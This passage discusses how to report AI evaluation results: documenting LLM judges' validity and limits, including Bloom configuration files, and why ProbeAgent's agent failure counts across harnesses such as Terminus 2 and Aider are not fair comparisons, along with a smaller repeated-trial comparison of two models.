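A report should include more about the oracle than its version number. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for language models used as judges, recommends reporting how the developers tested the judge's validity, its limitations and, where appropriate, separate results for different groups. It stresses that validity depends on how and in what context the scores are used, so a judge that works well in one search may not work in another. Gupta and colleagues similarly ask anyone who cites a Bloom result to include the configuration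 file, which records the behaviour's description, the choice of models and other settings.

ProbeAgent reports 1,244 failures, counting errors rather than failed runs. The number of distinct failures depends on the similarity setting used to group them, with 565 groups at one setting and 659 at a stricter one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 105 failures with one controlling program, Terminus 2, and none with another, Aider. We can't tell from the count alone whether the agent did everything right with Aider or few of its runs worked at all. With Terminus 2, 46% of the agent's runs timed out, compared with 12% to 13% with three other programs, under which it had 30 to 40 failures each.

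Huang and colleagues warn that these counts are not fair comparisons, because each search generated different tests. They therefore also ran each agent through 18 trials on the same five environments. Kimi K3 failed 4 of its 18 trials and GPT-5.4-nano failed 17. These results compare the two models on these environments, but they don't estimate how often either model fails in general, because the researchers had chosen environments that some agents passed and others failed.
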